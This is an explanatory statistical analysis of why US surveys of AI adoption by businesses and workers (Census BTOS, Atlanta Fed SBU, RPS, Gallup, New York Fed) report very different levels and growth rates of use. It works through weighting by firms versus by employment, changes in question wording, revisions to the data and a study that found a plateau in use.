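The supplement is good evidence that employees use AI without any formal decision by their employer, but it can't measure use that employees don't disclose. The roofer could say yes only because he knew about the chatbot. In a larger business, the person who fills in the form may not know what 60 colleagues do in their browsers, especially if the employer prohibits AI tools. Allen doubts that hidden use is still a major reason for the differences between surveys, because executives in the SBU report such high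 rates of AI use themselves.

Informal use that the respondent knows about still noticeably raises the total. If a business counted as a user whenever the company or anyone working there used AI, the rate for the winter of 2025–26 would be at least 23%, and 26% if 3% of businesses resembled the hotel.

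## Counting businesses and counting workers

The BTOS's 18% is the share of businesses that use AI, while the SBU's 78% is the share of workers whose employer uses it. The two figures would differ even if every business had given both surveys the same answer. For example, if a town has nine shops with ten employees each and one factory with 410, and only the factory uses AI, then 10% of the town's businesses use AI but 82% of its workers have an employer that does.

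### Two averages from the same answers

Both rates are weighted averages of the adoption rates at businesses of different sizes. With four size groups, the formula is

rate = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + w₃ × a₃ + w₄ × a₄

where a is the share of businesses in a group that use AI and w is the group's weight. In a firm-weighted rate, the weight is the group's share of all businesses. In an employment-weighted rate, it is the group's share of all jobs.

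Large firms are a small share of American firms but provide most of the jobs. In the official figures Allen gives, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms and provide 27% of jobs. Those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and provide 56% of jobs.

The table below applies both sets of weights to BTOS results from the first months of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau found that 37% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100 to 249 and less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The rates for the two smaller groups in the table, 17.5% and 28%, are assumptions. The first reproduces the national total of about 18%, and the second is a little below the rate for the next larger group.

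| Employees | Using AI | Share of firms | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Share of jobs | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 17.5% (assumed) | 95% | 16.6 | 26.6% | 4.7 |
| 50–99 | 28% (assumed) | 2.6% | 0.7 | 7.6% | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 32% | 1.5% | 0.5 | 9.7% | 3.1 |
| 250 or more | 37% | 0.9% | 0.3 | 56.2% | 20.8 |
| All | | | about 18 | | about 31 |

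In the same survey, 18% of businesses use AI, and those businesses account for 31% of jobs. If every firm in the largest size class adopted AI, the share of businesses using it would rise by about 0.6 percentage points, while the share of jobs at businesses using it would rise by 35 points.

The table's totals are close to the 18% and 32% that Bonney and colleagues calculated from the full BTOS data. For their broader measure, whether workers use AI in any of their tasks, weighting by employment raises the rate from 23% to 41%.

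No weighting of these four groups could lift the BTOS rate above 37%, the highest rate among them. Weighting each firm by its own headcount could in principle, because the largest firms in the top group may use more AI than firms with 300 employees. Bonney and colleagues found this pattern in information, finance and professional services, where 50% to 60% of very large firms used AI, rising to 60% to 70% when those firms were weighted by employment. With the same weighting, the rate for the whole economy was only 32%.

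### Use by firm size

The link between size and AI use was weaker under the BTOS's old wording, which covered only AI used in producing goods or services. According to Allen, the rates then followed a U shape, highest at businesses with 250 or more employees and those with one to four. Under the new wording, the smallest businesses report about as much use as others with fewer than 20 employees, and clearly less than larger ones. This is probably because larger companies are more likely to have a marketing team or a personnel department, where AI use now counts.

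Young firms probably account for some of the high rates of AI use that very small businesses used to report. Allen notes that younger firms tend to be small and to use AI actively. In British data, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found less AI use at older firms and at firms with older directors.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among businesses with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. This growth barely affects a rate that counts every business equally, because so few businesses are that large.

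Allen also points out that a large firm is more likely to have some AI use to report, even if AI matters less to its business. The effect of headcount alone is very strong. Suppose only one worker in a hundred used AI and these workers were scattered among firms at random. The chance that a firm with n employees had at least one of them would be

1 − 0.99^n

which is 4% for a firm with four employees and 92% for a firm with 250.

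Far more than 1% of workers use AI, so nearly every large firm would answer yes to the BTOS if any employee's use counted and the respondent knew about it. Since only 37% do, respondents at large firms must be leaving out much of their colleagues' AI use, either because they don't know about it or because they don't regard it as use by the business.

### What the executives reported

The 1,032 executives who answered the SBU's AI questions in November 2025 marked which of seven AI technologies, if any, their business currently used. The options were text generation using large language models, data processing using machine learning, image processing using machine learning, visual content creation, robotics, autonomous vehicles, and "other". A business counts as an AI user if the executive marked at least one.

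Allen's employment-weighted results are 78% for any AI and 54% for large language models. The unweighted results, which count each responding business once, are 69% and 46%.

Large firms make up a much bigger share of the panel than of the economy, so the unweighted 69% isn't the share of American businesses that use AI. Only 38% of the responding businesses had fewer than 50 employees, compared with 95% of all firms. The 78% is weighted by employment, according to a note to the chart, so it isn't a share of businesses either, although the text of *Firm Data on AI* describes it as "78% of firms".

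The two published versions make it possible to estimate what the SBU would have found if it had counted every American business once. Allen reports that the use of language models was similar in all size groups except the largest, so two rates are enough. Call them s for firms with fewer than 250 employees and L for larger ones. The larger firms were 27.4% of the sample and provide 56.2% of jobs, which gives two equations:

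0.726 × s + 0.274 × L = 46.4

0.438 × s + 0.562 × L = 54

The solution is about 39% for s and 66% for L. Since more than 99% of American firms have fewer than 250 employees, the firm-weighted rate for language models is also about 39%. The same method gives about 61% for AI of any kind, which is probably a little too high because use of AI in general varied more among the smaller size groups.

| Measure | Each business counted once | Weighted by employment |
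|---|---|---|
| BTOS, AI in a business function | 18% | 32% |
| BTOS, workers using AI in tasks | 23% | 41% |
| SBU, large language models | about 39% (estimated) | 54% |
| SBU, any AI technology | about 61% (estimated) | 78% |

### How much of the gap weighting explains

Allen considers several reasons why the BTOS, the RPS and the SBU disagree. He thinks the biggest is probably that the surveys have different samples and count different things. He argues that this accounts for a considerable share of the 60-point gap between the BTOS and the SBU, but he doesn't recalculate the BTOS figure with employment weights.

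The difference in weighting explains only about a quarter of the gap, or 14 to 17 points. When both surveys are weighted by employment, the SBU figure is still 46 points higher (78% against 32%). When each business is counted once, it is about 43 points higher (61% against 18%).

Differences in firm size between the samples can't explain the rest of the gap, because weighting already corrects for them, but other differences could matter. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, and well-run firms may also be more willing to join a central bank's panel. But the firms that reply to the BTOS aren't a random selection either, since nine in ten of those surveyed don't reply.

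Allen's explanation works much better for the gap between the SBU's 54% rate for language models and the 41% of workers who use generative AI in the RPS. An employment-weighted rate like the SBU's counts every worker at a business that uses the technology, so it should be higher than the share of workers who use it themselves.

### The list of technologies

Of the other differences, the SBU's list of technologies is the easiest to measure. The Census Bureau's own list raised the reported rate of AI use from 5.0% to 8.8%. A proportional increase would raise the BTOS's employment-weighted rate from 32% to about 56%.

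That allowance is generous, because the Census Bureau's list also had a longer recall period and a list probably adds proportionally fewer users when more businesses already say yes. Even so, it would account for only 24 of the 46 points.

Some of the SBU's options could also cover technology that many people wouldn't call AI. A factory owner might select "robotics" for a welding arm that repeats a fixed program. This can't explain much of the result, though. On average across the American, British, German and Australian surveys in *Firm Data on AI*, only 9% of businesses reported robotics and 3% autonomous vehicles. About 30% reported visual content creation, and a similar share reported data processing with machine learning.

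In the American results, 78% of workers were at businesses that used something on the list, and 54% were at businesses that used language models. Even the 54% figure is 22 points above the BTOS, whose question covers all kinds of AI, including language models. The length of the list therefore can't be the only reason for the difference. Naming the technology may also matter, because the BTOS's examples at the time included natural language processing but not language models or chatbots.

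### Who answers, and who doesn't know

About 70% of the SBU's respondents are chief executives, chief financial officers or other senior managers, whereas anyone at a business can fill in the BTOS. The Atlanta Fed recruits the executives by telephone, checks who they are and doesn't pay them. Yotzov and colleagues see this as an advantage over paid online surveys of executives, in which impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents. They also show that the panel's reports of sales and employment have tracked official statistics for a decade, which is good evidence that the respondents know their companies but doesn't test their answers about AI.

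Executives may know about software purchases that a bookkeeper doesn't. They also use AI a good deal themselves. In the SBU, 35% used it for up to an hour in a typical working week and 29% for between one and five hours. The average for American executives was 1.7 hours. Yotzov and colleagues calculated it by counting these groups as 0.5 and 3 hours and anyone above five hours as 7.5, which implies that about 9% were in the top group:

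(1.7 − 0.35 × 0.5 − 0.29 × 3) ÷ 7.5 = 0.087

In all, about 73% of the executives used AI in a typical week. Those who did are unlikely to overlook the technology when answering a survey about it.

But the executives don't seem to have counted all their own use. 54% reported that their business used language models, so at least 19% used some kind of AI themselves without reporting language models at the business. Some may have had other kinds of AI in mind, but others probably considered their chatbot use personal. If so, they were somewhat cautious about what they counted as business use, as the BTOS's respondents were.

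One in ten businesses answered "do not know" in the BTOS. If they used AI at the same rate as the rest, leaving them out would raise the employment-weighted rate from 32% to 36%. The answer may be more common at large firms, where no one person knows everything the firm does. But even if businesses with a fifth of all jobs had answered "do not know" and all of them used AI, the rate would be 52%, still 26 points below the SBU's. Respondents who wrongly answer "no" are probably a bigger problem.

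### Pressure to report AI use

Executives may also overstate their use of AI because investors and boards expect it. Allen suggests that soon after ChatGPT appeared, staff had reason to keep quiet about using it because many companies were worried about security, but that senior leaders may now want to present AI as making their business more efficient.

American executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 2.3% over three years, while employees expected 0.9%, which fits this account. But in the SBU, 91% of executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and 89% said the same about employment. If they had been keen to impress the Federal Reserve, they would surely have claimed some results. Some exaggeration is still possible, because marking a box on a list is easier than claiming a productivity gain, but it is unlikely to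 account for tens of percentage points.

As a rough estimate, the list could raise the BTOS's 32% to 56%, and leaving out the "do not know" answers would raise that to about 63%. The remaining 15 points would have to come from better-informed respondents, the kinds of firms that join the panel, exaggeration, and BTOS respondents who still think the question is about substantial use.

### A check from New York

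The New York Fed's business surveys help separate these explanations because they count firms rather than workers and still find much more AI use than the BTOS. Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports that 40% of service firms and 26% of manufacturers in New York and northern New Jersey had used AI in August 2025. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), also from Liberty Street Economics, gives shares of 61% and 51% a year later.

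The New York Fed occasionally adds AI questions to two monthly surveys, both of which have small samples. In August 2026, the *Business Leaders Survey* (2026) had 206 responses from service firms, and the *Empire State Manufacturing Survey* (2026) had 97 from manufacturers. By the formula for a simple random sample, the margins of error on the 2026 figures are about 7 percentage points for service firms and 10 for manufacturers. They were probably similar in 2025, since the *Business Leaders Survey* (2025) had 190 responses that December.

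Neither survey draws a new sample each time. Every month, the manufacturing questionnaire goes to the same pool of about 200 executives, usually chief executives or presidents, according to the financial exchange operator CME Group (2024).

The surveys ask whether a firm used AI in its business processes in the past six months and mention uses such as marketing, customer service and data management. They don't count firms that used AI only to search for information, so in one respect their definition is stricter than the BTOS's.

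The New York survey's 40% for service firms in 2025 is higher than the BTOS rate for even the largest businesses in 2026, so firm size alone cannot explain the difference. The local economy has a lot of finance and professional services, which use more AI, but the difference also appears within industries. In wholesale trade, 40% to 45% of the New York firms used AI, compared with 13% in the BTOS at the end of 2025. The New York survey probably included few wholesalers, so this comparison is rough, but the gap is very wide.

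Like the SBU, New York's surveys have a standing panel, senior respondents and a question that mentions particular uses. Their rates are also high, which supports the idea that these features matter more than whether a survey counts firms or workers.

The New York results also support Allen's suggestion that BTOS respondents are thinking of more substantial use. In August 2026 only 15% of New York's service firms said they had committed significant resources to AI, and three-quarters described their investment as minimal to modest, which could mean only using free tools. A business owner who thinks a free chatbot is too trivial to mention would answer no to the BTOS. If most owners thought that way, the national rate would be close to what the BTOS finds.

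### What employees say about their employers

Gallup asks workers about their organization as well as themselves. Kemp reports that in autumn 2025, 38% of employees said their organization had integrated AI technology to improve productivity, efficiency and quality, 41% said it had not, and 21% didn't know.

Gallup's 38% is a share of employees. Gallup samples people, and each describes one employer, so a company with 10,000 employees is a thousand times as likely to be included as a company with ten. The 38% therefore estimates an employment-weighted rate, as far as employees can judge it, and should be compared with the BTOS's 32% and the SBU's 78% rather than the BTOS's 18%.

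Gallup mixes up the two units on its page about AI at work. It first reports that 49% of US employees said in August 2026 that their organization had integrated AI, but a few lines later it gives the figure as "49% of U.S. organizations". If the ratio between the BTOS's two rates (18 to 32) also applied here, 49% of employees would correspond to about 28% of organizations.

The page then contrasts the 49% with the 32% of employees who use AI at least a few times a week to show that introducing AI doesn't guarantee its use. That conclusion is reasonable, and the comparison is better when the 49% is correctly treated as a share of employees, like the 32%.

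Gallup's 38% is much closer to the BTOS's 32% than to the SBU's 78%. If everyone who answered "don't know" worked for an organization that used AI, Gallup's rate would be 59%, still 19 points below the SBU's. Unless the companies on the SBU's panel are very unusual, some employees who say their organization doesn't use AI must work for companies whose executives would report that it does. For example, a cashier may not know that head office uses machine learning to forecast demand.

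Gallup's word "integrated" suggests a deliberate decision by the organization, and its question specifies a purpose, while the SBU asks only what the business currently uses. Gallup's sample also includes employees of schools, public agencies and other organizations that the SBU leaves out.

### Working for an AI user and using AI

An employment-weighted rate counts all 5,000 employees of a hospital if its radiologists use AI to read scans, including the cooks and the porters. It leaves out a clerk who uses a chatbot every day at a company that reports no AI use. The share of workers who use AI themselves is

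E × u + (1 − E) × v

where E is the share of workers at businesses that use AI, u is the share of those workers who use it themselves, and v is the share of all other workers who do.

Gallup found that in autumn 2025, 46% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 38% said their organization had integrated it. Even if everyone in that 38% used AI, another 8% of employees used it without saying that their organization had integrated it. The real share must be higher, because not everyone at an organization with AI uses it.

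The formula also reveals a problem with the BTOS. Its employment-weighted rate for worker tasks is 41%, the same as the share of workers in the RPS who use generative AI for their job. But the BTOS figure includes everyone at a business where anyone uses AI for a task, so it should be far higher than the share of workers who use AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if almost everybody at those businesses used AI and almost nobody elsewhere did. The RPS includes government staff and the BTOS doesn't, but that difference is much too small to explain the match. Unless the RPS greatly overstates AI use, many businesses that tell the BTOS their workers don't use AI are mistaken.

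With the SBU's figure for language models, E is 54%. To arrive at the RPS's 41% without any users at other businesses, u would have to be 76%. If u were 60%, which is still high, about 19% of workers at the other businesses would have to use generative AI:

(41 − 0.54 × 60) ÷ 0.46 = 18.7

Executives in New York put u much lower. Among firms that used AI in August 2026, the median share of workers using it was 17% at service firms and 7% at manufacturers, according to Liberty Street Economics. If u were 17% nationally, 69% of workers at businesses without language models would have to use generative AI to produce the RPS's total, which is implausible. A median gives small and large firms equal weight, so the share of all workers at these firms who use AI could be well above 17%. The executives probably also overlook some of their employees' use, or count only regular users.

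Allen calls the SBU's estimate a good upper bound on access to AI tools at work. That is true of tools that employers provide, but anyone with a phone can open a chatbot at work. The SBU's 78% also includes a truck driver whose company plans its routes with machine learning, even if he has no AI tool to use.

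## Whether the surveys agree on how fast use is growing

Surveys can give different figures for how many people use AI and still show the same increase in percentage points over time. A survey that overstates use by the same number of points in every round will still measure the increase correctly, but one whose error changes between rounds will not.

Suppose the true share of workers who use AI rises from 30% to 40%, which is ten percentage points, or a third. Three imperfect surveys would report that rise differently:

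| Survey | Before | After | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 30% | 40% | 10 | 33% |
| Always five points too high | 35% | 45% | 10 | 29% |
| Always misses a fifth of users | 24% | 32% | 8 | 33% |
| New question adds eight points halfway through | 30% | 48% | 18 | 60% |

Subtracting a survey's first reading from its second cancels any error that is the same number of percentage points in both, and dividing the second by the first cancels any error that is the same proportion in both. Neither calculation removes the effect of changing the question or the panel between readings.

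### The year to spring 2026

The table below gives Gallup's three levels of use and the share of workers in the RPS who use generative AI for their job. Bick and colleagues publish the RPS figure every quarter.

| Measure | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, daily | 8% | 10% | 12% | 13% | 15% | 16% |
| Gallup, frequent | 19% | 23% | 26% | 28% | 30% | 32% |
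| Gallup, any use | 40% | 45% | 46% | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| RPS, any use | 35.1% | 37.4% | 40.7% | 43.4% | 45.2% | |

In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the share of people reporting any use of AI rose by 12 percentage points in Gallup's survey and 10 in the RPS, relative increases of 30% and 29%. The margin of error on a yearly change is about 1.2 points for Gallup and, allowing for weighting, about 3 points for the much smaller RPS, so chance could easily explain the two-point difference.

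The surveys agree much less over single quarters. Between August and November 2025, Gallup's any-use figure rose by only one point, while the RPS had its fastest growth up to that time, according to Allen. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that Gallup's figure rose by four points in the next quarter, reaching half of employees for the first time. A single quarter is too short to measure growth reliably, particularly in the RPS, because most of its quarterly changes are smaller than its margin of error.

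Even a yearly change can depend heavily on the starting month. The RPS figure fell from 33.3% in August 2024 to 31.0% that November. Over the following year, it grew only 4.1 points from August to August but 9.7 points from November to November. Allen's note uses the November comparison.

### Daily use against any use

Gallup's figure for daily use nearly doubled in the year to the second quarter of 2026, from 8% to 15%, while any use rose by less than a third. A report based on daily use would therefore suggest much faster growth than one based on any use, although both figures come from the same question. In percentage points, however, any use grew more, by 12 points compared with seven for daily use.

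Daily use grew proportionally faster than any use partly because a share can't exceed 100%, so a share of 52% can't double. Odds, the share of users divided by the share of everyone else, avoid this problem because they have no upper limit. Daily use also grew faster by this measure. Its odds rose from 8/92 to 15/85, a factor of 2.0, while the odds for any use rose from 40/60 to 52/48, a factor of 1.6.

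Between the second quarter of 2025 and August 2026, the share of employees in Gallup's surveys who used AI daily rose from 8% to 16%. Subtracting Gallup's levels from one another shows that the share who used it a few times a week but not daily rose from 11% to 16%, while the share who used it less often was 21% at both dates. The net growth was therefore entirely in frequent use, though the occasional users weren't necessarily the same people at both dates. Newcomers may have replaced occasional users who had started using AI more often.

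In the second quarter of 2023, 4% of employees used AI daily, according to Sherwood News' *12 percent of american workers use artificial intelligence in their roles*, and 21% used it at all that year. Two years later the figures were 8% and 40%, so both had roughly doubled. Daily use has grown faster than overall use only since then.

The technology industry has followed the same pattern and is further along. In early 2026, North State Journal's *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (2026) reported signs that adoption there could be starting to level off. That was plausible for the share of employees using AI at all, which had only risen from 76% in August 2025 to 77% that autumn. But daily use in the industry then rose from 31% to 44% by August 2026, according to Gallup.

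In the RPS, by contrast, daily use grew at almost the same rate as any use and use in the last week. In November 2025, the latest month for which Allen's note gives a daily figure, 12% of workers had used generative AI every workday of the previous week, up 2.9 points, or 32%, from a year earlier. Over the same year, any use rose by 31% and use in the last week by 34%.

The two surveys seem to disagree on how fast daily use is growing, though the years they cover don't match exactly. The RPS already put daily use at 9.1% in November 2024, while Gallup's figure was still 8% in mid-2025. Gallup's figure was lower but rose faster, and both reached 12%. One possible reason is that Gallup asks people to describe a habit, and they may start calling themselves daily users before they use AI every workday. Another is the RPS's small sample, which leaves a margin of error of at least 1.4 points on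 its 2.9-point rise.

The RPS figures for working time also suggest that AI use has grown more through new users than through heavier use by each user. The FRED Blog reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose 54%, from 4.1% to 6.3%, while the share of workers who had used it in the past week rose 39%, from 28.2% to 39.2%. It concludes that existing users are using AI more. But according to ALFRED's *Real-Time Population Survey* (2026), a page in the St. Louis Fed's archive of economic data, the series on hours starts one quarter later than the series on users. In that later quarter, 26.4% of workers had used AI in the past week, so the share of workers using it grew 48% over the same period as the hours, which accounts for nearly all the growth in hours.

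### Growth among businesses

The first BTOS result under the November 2025 wording was 17.3%. The rate then stayed between 17% and 20% from December to May and was 19.8% in the period ending 3 May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. The Gallup survey and the RPS each had two rounds in roughly the same months.

| Measure | Nov 2025 | May 2026 | Change in points | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
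| BTOS, businesses using AI | 17.3% | 19.8% | 2.5 | 14% |
| RPS, any use | 40.7% | 45.2% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Gallup, any use | 46% | 52% | 6 | 13% |
| Gallup, daily use | 12% | 15% | 3 | 25% |

The first three rows show very different levels of use but similar growth rates. The similarity is partly luck, because BTOS results vary from round to round, and starting from Allen's figure of 18% for the end of 2025 would lower BTOS growth to 10%.

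The figure from the old BTOS question grew faster in relative terms, rising by 68% in the year to September 2025, compared with 31% for the RPS in the year to November. But the BTOS figure rose by only 3.9 percentage points, while the RPS figure rose by 9.7. Because the two surveys started from such different levels, either can look faster, depending on whether growth is measured in percent or in points. Pew Research Center's narrower measure also rose by 31%, from 16% to 21% in about a year.

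Surveys of workers and businesses also differed on which industries' AI use was growing fastest. Allen reports that in the BTOS the financial sector's rate rose by 127% in the year to September 2025. In the RPS, use in finance rose by around 30%, and manufacturing had the largest rise, at 58%. The RPS may include only a few hundred manufacturing workers per round, so the manufacturing figure is rough. The old BTOS question asked only about AI in producing goods or services, so it would not have counted a factory where only the office staff had started using chatbots.

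The Census Bureau found statistically significant growth in AI use only among businesses with at least 20 employees, but use may have grown among smaller ones too. Firms with 50 or more employees make up only 5% of the total, so a ten-point rise among them would add just half a point to the national rate. Unless AI use rose extraordinarily fast among firms with 20 to 49 employees, many of the new users behind the 2.5-point national rise must be firms with fewer than 20, where growth was too small for the survey to distinguish from chance.

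Businesses have been fairly good at predicting their own use. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% expected to be using AI within six months, and actual use at the end of June was in line with that, according to Allen. At the end of 2025, just over 20% expected to use it in the first half of 2026, and actual use in May was very close to that. In the survey rounds up to May, between 20% and 23% expected to be using it six months later, which suggests slow growth.

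### Breaks and revisions

The jump in the BTOS from 10% to 17% reflected a change in the survey's wording, not a real surge in use. The Census Bureau considered the change large enough to need a new time series, according to TechInformed. A break like this can also make use appear to fall when it has not.

The share of employees who told Gallup their employer had implemented AI fell from 44% in May 2025 to 37% in August, but the drop is misleading because Gallup added a "don't know" option that month. Kemp warns against comparing results from before and after the change.

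Growth before the break can still be compared with growth after it. Under the old format, the figure rose by 11 points, from 33% to 44%, in the year to May 2025. Under the new one, it rose by 12 points, from 37% to 49%, in the year to August 2026. Half of the second rise came in a single quarter, when the share went from 41% to 47%. Kemp (2026), in *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, argues that this was real adoption and not just greater awareness, because the share of employees who didn't know whether their employer used AI had stayed at one in five. That is reasonable but not conclusive, since some unsure employees could have learned that their employer used AI while a similar number who had thought theirs did not became unsure.

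The RPS series has no break, but its figures have been revised. For August 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming originally reported that about 28% of workers used generative AI for their job and that 24.1% had used it in the previous week, as quoted by Bailey in *Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis*. The current figures for that month are 33.3% and 28.2%. The share of all working-age adults using it for any purpose was also revised up, from 39.4% to 44.6%, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*.

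The reason is the order of the questions. Bick, Blandin and Deming corrected their earlier results for this after the experiment of August 2025. The revision changed the estimates of daily use least. Between the February and October 2025 versions of their paper, the estimate of use in the previous week for late 2024 as a whole rose from 23% to 27%, but the estimate of use on every workday rose only from 9% to 10%.

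Comparing the original 28% with the 45.2% for the second quarter of 2026 gives a rise of 17 points. The revised series gives a rise of 12, so nearly a third of the apparent growth comes from the revision. The original figure still appears in articles and reading lists from 2024 that nobody has reason to update.

The revised series is somewhat uncertain because the correction is based on one experiment. If half of that round's roughly 3,500 workers saw each version, the margin of error on the measured effect would be about three points. The same uncertainty applies to the RPS's 10-point rise in the year to the second quarter of 2026, since the earlier reading also predates the new order.

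### A survey that found a plateau

One survey of workers contradicts the others. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, found that generative AI use at work reached about 30% early in 2025, climbed to the mid-to-high 30s, and then leveled off in the second half of the year, and they mention a decline in late 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026), which tracks all three surveys, also shows Hartley and colleagues' figure falling while Gallup's and the RPS's rise towards 50%.

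The study is mainly about workers' fears. On average, workers saw a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years. To measure use, Hartley and colleagues surveyed 25,146 people in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. They drew the sample at random from the panel of Dynata, a commercial survey company, but everyone on the panel had volunteered to join it. Their main question, "Do you use generative AI for your job?", comes word for word from the RPS.

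The study's estimate of daily use matches those of the other surveys. About 33% of those who used generative AI at work did so five days a week, a figure that Allen dates to December 2025. If 36% of workers used it at work, then 12% of all workers did so five days a week, the same share as in Gallup's survey and the RPS a month earlier.

The surveys disagree about the trend in total use, and chance could explain part of the disagreement. Each wave had about 4,200 respondents, so a change between two waves has a margin of error of at least two points, and a real rise of two or three points could look like no rise. But the RPS figure rose six points between August 2025 and February 2026, and a rise that large is unlikely to be hidden by chance.

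The make-up of the sample may matter more. Hartley and colleagues weight their results by age, race and two levels of education, with some mention of sex, but not by occupation. The RPS does weight by occupation, and *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) reports that use in that survey during 2025 ranged from 63% in computing and mathematics to 19% in personal services. If one wave included five percentage points fewer programmers and five more hairdressers and childcare workers, the overall rate of use would fall by about two points. Weighting by age and education would correct only some of that fall.

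Other differences affect the level of use more than the trend. The study includes workers over 65, and it still asks whether people have heard of generative AI and whether they have ever used it before asking about their job. A "no" to either question ends the questionnaire. These filters lower the result in every wave, so on their own they wouldn't create a plateau. They could if repeat panel members learned that answering "no" ends the questionnaire early, but that is only a guess.

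The last wave is also slightly harder to compare with the earlier ones because the survey changed. From March 2026, Hartley and colleagues asked everyone who had heard of generative AI how likely they were to lose their job to it, just before asking whether they used it. In the four previous waves, they asked only people who used it at work about job loss, and did so after the question about use. Thinking about losing their job to AI may have made some people less willing to say that they used it. The change can't explain the decline in late 2025.

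Hartley and colleagues support their result with a fall in Google searches for "ChatGPT" and "Gemini". This evidence is weak because people who use a chatbot every day open the app or a bookmark instead of searching for its name, so searches could fall as use becomes routine.

Gallup's evidence against a plateau is stronger. Its samples are more than five times as large, it recruits its panel at random, and its any-use figure rose by five points between August 2025 and February 2026, about four times the margin of error. The RPS figure also fell by more than two points in a quarter in November 2024. That could have looked like a plateau at the time, but a year later the figure was almost ten points higher.
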